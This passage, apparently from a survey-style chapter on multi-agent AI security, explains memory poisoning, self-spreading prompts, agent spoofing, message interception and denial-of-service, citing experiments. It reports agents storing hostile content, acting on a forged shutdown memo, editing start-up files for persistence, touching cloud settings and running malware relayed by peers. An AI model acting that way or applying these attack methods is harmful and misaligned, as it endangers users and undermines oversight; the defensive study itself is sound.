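Memory also allows an attack to cause harm later, as an experiment by Emergence AI demonstrates. The company's earlier study, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran agents in five simulated worlds for 15 days. The later experiment had eight worlds, set up as towns, with ten agents in each. According to Inc. Russia, seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, voted, built tools and kept memories. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the one that used Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy.

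Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers attacked in three waves. The agents first received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally a message that contained the hostile instructions directly. In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face the attack, agents recognised the danger and warned one another. Some still went on interacting with the content, and in several cases agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

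On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. The agents in every town began to act on the memo without checking it first. The Gemini town passed an act to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes. Several agents in the DeepSeek town investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to issue a public denial.

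Emergence AI ran each town only once and designed the environment to expose weaknesses, so the experiment shows that agents can recognise hostile content and still store it, but not how often they do. This also matters for testing defences, because a model that correctly labels an attack in a test may still act on it in a long-running team.

A study in the journal *IEEE Access* analysed 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents that keep information between sessions. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* ("AI agents have learned to hide an attack in their own memory") lists four families of attack: chain poisoning, policy overwriting, backdoor activation and slow drift. A backdoor is stored content that stays inactive until a trigger appears, and slow drift changes an agent's behaviour in small steps. Both can look harmless until the last few interactions of a task, so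 a check that examines one prompt at a time misses them. The attacks were simulations built for the study, so their number doesn't measure how common such attacks are in practice. The mechanism also exists in commercial software. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used planted text to alter the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the instructions carried over into later sessions.

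Even careful checks of each entry as it enters memory do not solve this problem. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that such checks admit records that look harmless but become harmful later, when a trigger appears or when an agent retrieves several records together. Suppose one entry in the scheduling team's memory gives a new address for room requests, and another, added a week later, requires room requests to include the full list of attendees. Either entry could be genuine, but an agent that retrieves both will send the list to the new address.

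### How self-copying content spreads

Two projects from 2024, Morris II and Prompt Infection, introduced self-copying prompts for language models. Morris II is named after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. A self-copying prompt instructs each infected agent to reproduce the prompt and to carry out a payload, which is whatever else the attacker wants the agent to do.

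*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text and modelled its spread mathematically. Each agent had an album of recently seen images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other agent answered and saved the image. The attackers altered one image so that an agent holding it would tend to pick it every time, and so that it would provoke harmful questions and answers. They placed it in one agent's album. In a simulation with one million agents, almost all were misbehaving after 27 to 31 rounds.

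Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image at time $t$, measured in rounds. When the number of agents is large, the share changes according to

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, c\,(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The infection rate $\beta$ is the probability that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Each carrier behaves harmfully with probability $\alpha$ in a given round, so the share of agents behaving harmfully is $\alpha c$. The value of $\alpha$ affects how much damage the image does but not how it spreads.

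The term $c(1-c)$ is the chance that a questioner carries the image and its partner does not. The division by two is there because only questioners pass the image on, and they make up half of the population. At the start, when hardly any agents are carriers, $1-c$ is close to 1. Each round then adds about $\beta c/2$ new carriers and removes $\gamma c$ old ones. The infection grows if $\beta > 2\gamma$ and dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Above the threshold, the share of carriers settles at

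$$c_\infty = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

If one of 1,000 agents starts as a carrier, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the infection grows because 0.5 is more than 0.2. It settles at $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 60\%$ of the agents and reaches half that level, 30%, after about 43 rounds. With a million agents and one initial carrier, it would reach 30% after about 89 rounds. Making the population a thousand times larger only roughly doubles the time, because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

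If the recovery rate rises to $\gamma = 0.3$ and the infection rate stays at $\beta = 0.5$, the infection dies out from any starting level, because twice the recovery rate is 0.6, which exceeds the infection rate. With 100 carriers among the 1,000 agents at the start, about six remain after 50 rounds.

In this simulation, an agent recovered only when new images pushed the malicious one out of its fixed-length album. Gu and colleagues note that a longer album lowers $\gamma$, so agents with longer memories are harder to cure. If an agent keeps its files indefinitely, $\gamma$ is close to zero unless somebody cleans them up, so almost any infection rate exceeds the threshold.

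The assumption that any agent may meet any other is the weakest part of the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates attacks that travel between different people's assistants through shared files. Its largest simulations had 30 assistants, which makes 870 possible pairs of writer and reader. The reader read at least one of the writer's files in only 77 to 148 of those pairs (9% to 17%). In such a network, groups with few links to the rest may stay uninfected for a long time, while an assistant whose files many others read can spread an infection faster than the average rates suggest.

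### Mind viruses

The image in *Agent Smith* spread because the software copied it automatically. *Mind Viruses*, a 2026 paper by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL, studies ideas that have to persuade agents in order to spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on, and tests such ideas in a small coding team and in a long chain of brief encounters between agents.

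The six agents on the coding team took programming tasks from a shared queue and ran for 30 turns each. They could edit files, run commands, message one another and write to a memory file. The researchers infected one agent through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, and allowed it only to send messages. To find prompts that spread well, they had another model, Kimi K2.5, write variations. They kept the variations that infected the most agents and repeated the process. They counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea.

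Two of the four ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The benign ideas generally spread across models. The AI supremacy prompt infected teams of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one of 20 trials, Gemini agents abandoned their programming and tried to write to the settings of the cloud machine they ran on. Agents more often changed start-up files so that the message would persist.

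The prompts spread much less when the infected agent could contact only one colleague, who could then contact the rest. They had evolved in teams where the infected agent could message everyone, and they often failed to spread from the colleague to the rest. Much of the apparent contagion in the fully connected team therefore came from one infected agent repeatedly messaging the others.

The researchers tested how an idea spreads over many steps by building a chain of paired agents. In each pair, an infected agent and a clean one run on separate machines and exchange messages for one session. The software then erases their conversation, so an agent has only its files the next time it starts. One file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's identity and goals, and the software inserts its contents into the system prompt. The researchers copied this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous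 agents. If the clean agent ends up with files likely to make it spread the idea, it becomes the infected agent in the next pair.

Some ideas survived largely intact over chains of up to ten hand-overs, but many changed. A prompt about American dominance turned into a note about dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The infection rate stayed level during such changes, so agents kept passing something on even after the attacker's message was lost. The prompts that kept their content usually included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

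Papadopoulos and colleagues also evolved prompts that made agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four kinds spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with infection rates that stayed roughly constant after a small early drop. A prompt for stealing secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

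| Where the infected agent held the text | Share of later attempts | Passed it on successfully | Sender failed to spread it | Recipient did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Weighting the two lower rows by their shares gives an overall success rate of about 50% for agents after the first, and SOUL.md accounts for about 96% of those successes. Where the text was saved mainly affected whether an agent passed it on. Agents that had saved it in a file other than SOUL.md often overlooked it when they next started, and they failed to spread it in 68% of attempts. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an infection with success rate $p$ tends to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others, or more than two at a 50% success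 rate.

Resistance varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even when the researchers put the text in its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. The action prompts were worded as routine maintenance or harmless tradition, which suggests that a model can refuse an openly hostile ideology and still accept a harmful procedure that sounds useful.

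Agents with tasks to do were less likely to spread the text, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents told that they were on a social network trusted messages less. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce a text that spread through posts alone. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional virus, a script that overwrote SOUL.md directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence of great success.

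Microsoft's testers, however, found that agent worms could spread over several hops on a live internal platform and collect private data on the way. More than 100 agents acted for different people there in forums, private messages and joint tasks. Although this was a security test rather than an outside attack, the agents had varying models, instructions and memories, which makes the setting more realistic than a chain of identical pairs. A failure to spread on one imitation social network is therefore weak evidence that other platforms are safe.

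Some experimental teams exchange hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally, instead of text. Poisoning could also work through these vectors, and people would find it harder to notice because a text filter cannot read them and an agent cannot quote a suspicious sentence to warn another agent. Poisoning can be hard to notice in text too. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research in which an infected agent changed the dispositions of others without either side noticing. Usually only a compatible model can interpret the vectors, so an infection might stop where the team switches from one model to another.

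### Testing the defences

If provenance labels carry over into summaries, as in information-flow control, the claim about the building keeps its source, and Alice's agent can see that both entries come from one unverified web page. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a system that keeps a hidden record for every item in memory. The record covers how trustworthy the item's origin is, how hazardous its content looks, who may read it, whether it is still active, what happened when agents used it, and the chain of events that produced it. Before one agent can read another's shared item, a gate checks that the item is active and that the reader has permission. Most of the tests use an attacker who does not know about the guard, so the results probably overstate how well it works.

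A label records where a claim came from but cannot establish whether it is true. A malicious member's contribution to a successful task comes from a trusted source and has a good record, so a guard that rewards both might trust it more. Ranking memories by trust also does not help if the only entry about the building's closing time comes from the planted page, because that entry will rank first however little the software trusts it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assumes that some poisoned content will get in and measures how useful the memory remains while it is there. That is a sensible standard for agents that browse the web, since they cannot avoid reading what strangers write.

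Restricting who can write to memory works best for the files with the most influence. In the mind virus chain, agents could rewrite SOUL.md, which then became part of their own instructions. If the file had been read-only, the text could have survived only in other files, where the success rate was 17%. An infected agent would then have needed to meet about six others, instead of two, for the infection to grow. This estimate may overstate the protection, because an attacker could evolve a new text for the remaining files. The drawback of a read-only file is that agents can no longer adjust their own standing instructions, so a person has to make or approve each change.

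Quarantine means holding back a suspect entry until someone has checked it, or isolating an infected agent until someone has cleaned its files. In the model of Gu and colleagues, holding back entries lowers the infection rate $\beta$, and cleaning agents raises the recovery rate $\gamma$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, roughly the rate for the mind viruses, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.25, which means an agent stays infected for at most four rounds on average. This is only a rough guide, since the mind virus agents did not meet at random in a large population. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the threshold. Quarantine also has to cover everything derived from the bad entry. In the DeepSeek town, a public correction did not stop the false memo from circulating, and deleting the original line about the building would leave the note by Alice's agent in place. Derived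 entries can be found only if the system was already recording provenance before the attack.

The simplest measure, a warning, had the most striking result. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the agents' SOUL.md about "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Infections fell almost to zero and stayed there when the researchers evolved new prompts to get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text. But the warning describes self-spreading content, which is easy to recognise once an agent knows to look for it. It may not help against an ordinary false fact, such as a wrong closing time. Warnings also worked less well in the Emergence AI towns, where agents warned one another about the attack and some still saved the hostile content. Those warnings came from peers during the attack, whereas the SOUL.md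 paragraph was in each agent's instructions from the start, which may explain some of the difference.

All these measures can make cooperation harder. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues called this effect the multi-agent security tax in a 2025 paper of that name. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an observed trade-off: stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents collaborate less efficiently and perform worse on their tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the agents in the 2025 study had a very limited set of tools, so the size of the effect may differ in teams that write code or manage files. In the scheduling team, a quarantine may hold back a true notice that the Computer Science Building now closes at 14:00 until after the agents have booked a room that will be locked. A warned agent may refuse to save a legitimate new procedure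 because another agent has asked it to pass the procedure on. A fair test of a warning would count the useful messages that agents reject as well as the infections that the warning prevents.

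## Spoofing, and what authentication proves

When Bob's agent reads that Alice prefers 9:00, it needs some reason to believe that Alice's agent wrote the message. Agents usually go by the name on the message, the sender's place in the workflow, a key the members share, or the sender's description of itself. Spoofing works by imitating one of these.

### How agents recognise one another

A name in a message is the easiest of these to imitate. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that agents often identify each other by conversational context and role descriptions, whereas older distributed systems would use cryptography. Anyone who can get text to an agent can label it as coming from Alice's agent. If the message-delivery software fills in the sender's name itself, an ordinary member can no longer forge it, but whoever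 controls that software can.

When a system identifies agents by their position in the workflow, the orchestrator sends a task to a position and assumes the reply comes from the agent it assigned there. To impersonate that agent, an attacker has to get its own process to answer from that position.

A shared key is a secret that all members hold. The sender combines it with the message to compute a short code, and the recipient repeats the computation to check that the codes match. An outsider cannot produce a valid code without the key, but any member can. If the ten scheduling agents share one key, Charlie's agent can write a message in Alice's name that passes the check. A separate key for each pair of agents would prevent this, but ten agents would need 45 keys.

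An agent that uses the A2A protocol describes itself in an agent card, which lists its identity, network addresses and functions (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026, in the A2A security benchmark *A2ASecBench*). Other agents look up the card in a registry to decide which agent to give a task. A2A deliberately hides an agent's internal workings, which protects trade secrets but leaves readers of the card with little means of checking it.

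### Substitution during a retry

Calls to agents and tools often fail, and the usual remedy is to retry them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose an orchestrator calls its research agent and gets an error. It repeats the call, and the attacker's process answers in the agent's place, in the correct format. The orchestrator does not check whether it has reached the same agent as before, so it accepts the answer and passes it on.

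Let $a_i$ be the genuine agent, $\rho_i$ its slot and $p$ whichever process answers. Write $\mathrm{id}(p)$ for the agent that the orchestrator takes $p$ to be. A safe system would satisfy

$$\mathrm{id}(p) = a_i \iff \mathrm{verify}_{\mathrm{cred}}(p, a_i) = 1$$

In words, the orchestrator treats $p$ as $a_i$ exactly when $p$ passes a cryptographic check of a credential that belongs to $a_i$. According to Bappy and colleagues, current frameworks check only whether $p$ answers at $\rho_i$. The attack works when an impostor $p^*$ answers there and

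$$\mathrm{id}(p^*) = a_i \quad \text{although} \quad \mathrm{verify}_{\mathrm{cred}}(p^*, a_i) = 0$$

Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, in which human annotators had marked 836 errors, and found it in 77 runs (52.4%). In 45 runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the new call reached the same endpoint. Nobody attacked these runs, so the figures measure how often there was an opportunity for substitution, not how often substitution happens.

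The opportunity may also be less common in teams than in the runs as a whole. The researchers found it in 83.9% of the runs on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, and in 44.0% of those on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. The programming runs used a single agent, so an attacker could imitate its tools but not another agent. The GAIA runs used two levels of agents, so their figure is the better guide to teams.

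The researchers then attacked a team of ten agents directly, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Impostors replaced up to two of the three agents working in parallel. Later agents accepted and forwarded the impostors' content in 76% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model. This attack damaged the final answers less than the paper's other attacks did, because agents that reviewed the work filtered out some of the false content.

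These rates assume the attacker already holds the slot. The experiment does not measure how hard it is to get it, which might require taking over a server or the registry that matches names to addresses. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the team's design and not in the model. Their formal argument is circular because it defines a successful attack as a failed check, which excludes the model by definition. The small differences in rates between the three models are better evidence. Even a more capable model cannot tell from a well-formatted answer which process produced it.

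### False agent cards and labels

Li and colleagues describe two ways to abuse an agent card. In agent-card spoofing, the attacker publishes a card that closely resembles a genuine one but leads to the attacker's address. In capability cloaking, the attacker registers an agent openly but leaves some of its abilities off the card. If $U_{\mathrm{decl}}$ is the set of abilities on the card and $U_{\mathrm{act}}$ the set the agent really has, cloaking means that

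$$U_{\mathrm{act}} \setminus U_{\mathrm{decl}} \neq \varnothing$$

so at least one real ability is missing from the card. A travel agent might book flights as promised and also copy passport details, for example.

To test spoofing, the researchers show an agent one genuine card and ten altered versions, and count any wrong choice as a success for the attacker. An agent that guessed at random would choose wrongly 91% of the time, so a very high success rate means that the agent cannot tell the cards apart, not that the fakes are especially persuasive. For cloaking, they measure how much worse the team performs on ordinary tasks, which would miss an agent that does its job well while copying the data.

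A label can also mislead by making an agent seem more trustworthy than it is. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators that choose among four subagents, one of which has a risky goal. The labels show which model each subagent runs on, how powerful that model is, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks, the labels are false. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the tool for cleaning up temporary files would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as a member of its own model family, and that subagent ran the tool. The subagent that really belonged to the family only inspected the script, and another checked the result after the files had been deleted.

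The benchmark covers 27,826 valid runs, with orchestrators that include GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response almost three times as often when the family labels were swapped, but some of this difference may come from the underlying models, because each task pairs a set of labels with a choice of models. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 systems. The risky subagent kept control after a contradiction in only 760 runs, a small part of the data.

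Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Verifying the labels would also have stopped the swap in the disk-space example. But an orchestrator that prefers its own model family would still be choosing for a poor reason, and a subagent with a true label can still have a risky goal.

### Intercepting and rewriting messages

Attackers can also change the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one victim agent but cannot change any agent or reach other channels. The attacker knows the team's task but not which models the team uses or how the agents are connected.

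A language model runs the attack in a loop. It reads the intercepted messages, judges how well its last instruction worked, and writes a new one that fits the victim's role. With $G$ for the attacker's goal, $M^t$ for the messages intercepted in round $t$ and $I^{t-1}$ for the previous instruction, the new instruction is

$$I^t = A^{\mathrm{ad}}(I^{t-1}, M^t, G)$$

where $A^{\mathrm{ad}}$ is the attacking model. The victim reads the instruction and replies to its colleagues under its own name, so the attack reaches them through a genuine member.

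He et al. tested attacks with two goals. One was to make the team produce a chosen output, such as a wrong answer to a science question or a program with an extra function that lists a user's files. The other was to make the team refuse to help. They used small teams built on GPT-4o with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and four topologies. The ranges below cover both frameworks and two datasets for each kind of task.

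| Topology | Chosen wrong answer | Chosen function added to code | Refusal, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77–93% | 95–99% | 85–99% |
| Tree | 41–52% | 90–95% | 70–94% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 44–73% | 92–96% | 75–97% |
| Random links | 41–61% | 73–83% | 64–96% |

Chains were the most vulnerable because every agent after the victim depends on what the victim passes on. Agents that could discuss an answer sometimes noticed it was wrong. An extra function is easier to miss than a wrong answer because the program still does what the user asked. The comparison between trees and fully linked teams is uncertain because the paper swaps some of their Camel results from one table to another.

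The attacker's timing and wording also mattered. In a fully linked AutoGen team answering biology questions, intercepting messages to the second speaker worked in 43.9% of cases, while intercepting messages to the third worked in 95.3%. When the attacking model used its least persuasive prompt, the success rate against the second speaker was only 13.6%.

The attack also worked on two existing programs that use teams of agents to write software. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, it succeeded in 76% to 100% of attempts. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts through the agents playing technology officer or programmer, but never through those playing chief executive or product officer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, so a planning agent has few chances to insert code. This limits the damage without checking any agent's identity. Current success rates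 may be lower, because GPT-4o is now an old model and He and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often against teams with stronger models. But attack methods have also improved. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) trains a model to plan its changes over several rounds and keep them hard to notice.

### Building an authenticated message

A digital signature solves the problem with shared keys. Each agent has a private key, which it alone can use, and a public key, which everyone may know. The agent computes the signature from the message with its private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. If $s$ is the sender, $r$ the recipient, $t$ the task, $n$ a one-time number, $e$ the expiry time and $b$ the body, Alice's agent computes

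$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_A}(s, r, t, n, e, b)$$

where $k_A$ is its private key. The signature has to cover every field, because an attacker could change any field it left out.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice's agent | Using another agent's name, because the recipient checks the signature against the named agent's public key |
| Recipient | Bob's agent | Redirecting a genuine message to someone else |
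| Task | Monday's schedule | Using a genuine message in another task |
| One-time number | A long random number | Replay, in which an attacker delivers the same message again |
| Expiry | 10:05 | Holding a message back and delivering it once it is out of date |
| Body | "Cancel Alice's 15:00 meeting" | Rewriting the content, because the signature no longer matches |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | Forging a message without the sender's private key |

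Replay needs a separate defence because the attacker resends a signed message unchanged, so the signature is still valid. Suppose Alice's agent cancels a 15:00 meeting and then books another in the same slot. An attacker who recorded the cancellation can send it again. Bob's agent can recognise the copy if it keeps a list of the one-time numbers it has seen. The expiry time keeps this list short. If messages expire after five minutes and two arrive every second, the agent needs to remember only about 600 numbers.

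The same kind of number protects retries. The orchestrator puts a new one in each request, and the genuine agent includes it in its signed answer. An impostor without the private key cannot sign an answer, and a replayed answer contains the wrong number. To prevent Agent-in-the-Middle, the victim's software has to reject unsigned instructions and any message whose signature does not match. The attacker can still block messages. Numbering messages in sequence shows that one is missing but does not recover its text, so signatures protect a team's integrity better than its availability.

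Ordinary software should verify each message's signature before the model sees the message. A language model cannot reliably verify a signature by reading it, and an attacker can easily write "signature verified" in the text. The private key should also stay outside the model's context, so that a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal it.

Authentication works only if Bob's agent knows which public key belongs to Alice's agent. If Charlie can register his own key under Alice's name, Bob's agent will accept his forged messages. A person or service therefore has to vouch for the match between names and keys, and becomes a target. A correct match also doesn't stop one party from registering several valid identities.

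### Proving that an agent acts for a user

Alice's agent may also have to prove that Alice authorised it to cancel meetings. If it logs in with her password, the server cannot distinguish the agent from Alice and will let it do anything she can. Delegation gives the agent a narrower authority of its own:

1. Alice signs in to a service that the calendar server trusts, and approves what the agent may do.
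2. The service signs a token that names Alice, her agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It might allow changes to this week's meetings but no access to past ones.
3. The agent sends the token with its request, which it signs with its own private key.
4. The calendar server checks both signatures and refuses any action outside the limits.

The agent's signature in the third step matters because many tokens work for anyone who holds them. If a token is tied to the agent's key, a thief can't use it without that key.

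If Alice's agent gives part of the work to a room-booking agent, it should obtain a new token with narrower limits. Writing $L_j$ for the set of actions the token allows after $j$ hand-overs, the rule is

$$L_{j+1} \subseteq L_j$$

so no agent in the chain can grant more authority than it received. The token should also keep the names of Alice and the agents involved, so that a server can see for whom the last agent is acting.

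Most of the parts for such a system already exist. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a standard for exchanging tokens that can record both a user and the party acting for them. The IETF also has a working group on workload identities, which belong to running pieces of software instead of people. These identities suit retries, because a different copy of the same service may legitimately answer the second call, and each copy can prove that it belongs to that service. Engineers have submitted draft proposals to apply these methods to AI agents, but the drafts are not standards.

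In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a project about identity and authorisation for AI agents. The A2A protocol has allowed signed agent cards since version 0.3, released in July 2025. A signed card lets a reader detect changes and check who issued it, if the reader trusts the issuer's key. But signing is optional, and a signature does not show whether an agent has abilities missing from its card.

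Practice seems to lag behind these designs. Mao and colleagues note that routing software accepts the identity information on cards without verifying it, despite new work on credentials that would tie that information to a responsible party.

### Why a valid signature does not make a message safe

A valid signature shows that somebody used the sender's private key to sign that exact message. A compromised agent is still a team member with a valid key, so when planted text leads it to write something harmful, its software signs the message as usual and the signature correctly identifies the sender. The recipient therefore cannot use the signature to tell a compromised agent from an honest one.

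Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $V$ be the event that a message passes the check, $C$ that its sender is compromised and $H$ that its sender is honest:

$$\frac{P(C \mid V)}{P(H \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid C)}{P(V \mid H)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(H)}$$

Messages from compromised and honest members both pass authentication, so $P(V \mid C)$ and $P(V \mid H)$ are both 1, and passing doesn't change the odds that the sender is compromised. If one member in 100 is compromised and all members send equally many messages, a message that passes still has a one in 100 chance of coming from a compromised member.

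The same limit applies to self-copying content, because, as Chu points out, each compromised agent passes it on through its normal interface and the attacker needs no access to the channels. It also applies to the attack on Google's repository and to protocol pivoting, where every sender is genuine.

A signature still helps in these cases because it identifies the member that sent the harmful message, so the team can revoke that member's key. It also keeps out attackers who control only a channel. But it may do harm if agents trust their peers enough to treat a verified member's requests as safe.

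In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this trust by testing whether 17 models would install malware that gave an attacker control of the computer. In the direct test, the agent received the text of an infected document and was asked to judge whether it was malicious and, if it seemed safe, to run the command it contained. In the peer test, one agent retrieved the document and asked a second agent to run the command. Seven models (41.2%) ran it in the direct test and 14 (82.4%) in the peer test. Eight models refused the direct request but obeyed a peer, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

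A May 2026 revision of the paper weakens this contrast. It tests 18 models with six prompts each and counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six succeeds. Its detailed results also let readers calculate the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Measure | Direct request | Planted document, one agent | Request from a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version: vulnerable models | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
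| 2026 version: vulnerable models | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 2026 version: successful attempts | 74% | 58% | 81% |

By the last measure, requests from peers succeeded in 88 of 108 attempts and direct requests in 80, a much smaller difference than the widely quoted one. The difference comes entirely from the four models that best resisted direct requests: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. They obeyed 6 of 24 direct requests but 18 of 24 from peers. The other 14 models obeyed 74 of 84 direct requests and 70 of 84 from peers. Some of the rise among the resistant models could be chance, because models picked for their low scores on one test tend to score higher on the next. Even so, a threefold increase suggests that a model's resistance to hostile requests from a user may not extend to those from other agents.

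The change of sender may not explain all of this increase. The direct prompts contained suspicious wording, such as demands to act at once or to ignore prior knowledge, and a model that refused them may have reacted to that wording. In the published example of the peer attack, the calling agent removed the wording and passed on only the command. To isolate trust in peers, an experimenter would have to send the same message twice and change only the name of the sender.

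All the models in the study date from July 2025 or earlier. Bappy and colleagues found that newer models often accepted an impostor's work, and Mao and colleagues found that newer models gave more authority to some labels than to others. Neither group compared requests from peers with direct requests, so it is not known whether current models still trust peers more than users.

Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tool meant only for testing network connections. Direct requests and planted documents could still make the models run the malicious command through it, but the peer attack failed on all three because the receiving agent took only the network address from the message. When the researchers replaced this tool with a file-search program that can also run other commands, the peer attack succeeded on all three.

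## Denial of service: exhausting context, money and time

A denial-of-service attack makes a team of agents stop, stall or cost too much to run. Every message can be true and carry a valid signature, because the harm comes from the amount of work the messages cause. An attacker can fill the agents' context windows, spend the team's money, or use up the time available for a decision.

A context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once. Providers measure it in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually bill by the token. Every call to the model has to fit the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any board posts it loads, with room left for an answer. Suppose the scheduling agents have a window of 200,000 tokens and their normal work takes up 40,000. Sixteen posts of 10,000 tokens each would fill the rest, and one more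 would make the next call fail, as happened in all of Terrarium's overflow runs. Because all ten agents load the same board, each would fail the next time it read the board.

Software can prevent the error by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary. But dropping the oldest messages may remove Alice's preferences and keep the filler. Writing a summary requires another call to a model, which has to process the filler first.

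Running out of money usually stops a team later, because the agents carry on until they reach a spending limit or somebody sees the bill. Time can run out even when the team uses few tokens. If Bob's agent waits all night for a reply that never comes, it may finish the schedule too late for the 8:00 meeting.

### Attacks and accidental loops

Agents can also exhaust these resources without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches source code for loops that can keep calling models, tools or other agents with no effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. Fourteen of the confirmed loops were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The true total is probably higher, since a comparison with other methods found seven loops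 that the program had missed. The study does not show how often any of these loops actually ran without end.

A virtual assistant published by Nvidia had no limit on retries when the model returned an empty answer. Each time, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again. A malfunctioning model could keep this loop going, and so could a document written to make the model return nothing. Either would cause repeated calls, lengthen the message history and raise the bill.

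An investigator can tell them apart by running the task again without the suspect document. If the loop continues, the fault lies in the code or the model. If it stops, the document probably triggered it. That does not prove intent, because a corrupted file could have the same effect. Whatever the cause, the code needs a limit on the loop.

### Why teams multiply the cost

A long message costs a team more than it costs a single agent, because every member may read it and may do so many times. Suppose $n$ agents each reread the whole shared board once in each of $R$ rounds. A message of $m$ tokens, posted before the first reading, then adds

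$$n \times R \times m$$

tokens of reading. With ten agents, five rounds and a message of 10,000 tokens, that makes 500,000 tokens, or 50 times the length of the message. The attacker posts it once, and the team pays for every reading.

Early messages do the most damage. A message posted just before round $k$ adds $n(R-k+1)m$ tokens, so the same text posted before the last round would add only 100,000. An attacker who posts a new message of this length before every round adds

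$$n\,m\,\frac{R(R+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is 1.5 million in the example. If the discussion lasts ten rounds instead of five, the figure rises to 5.5 million, because the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

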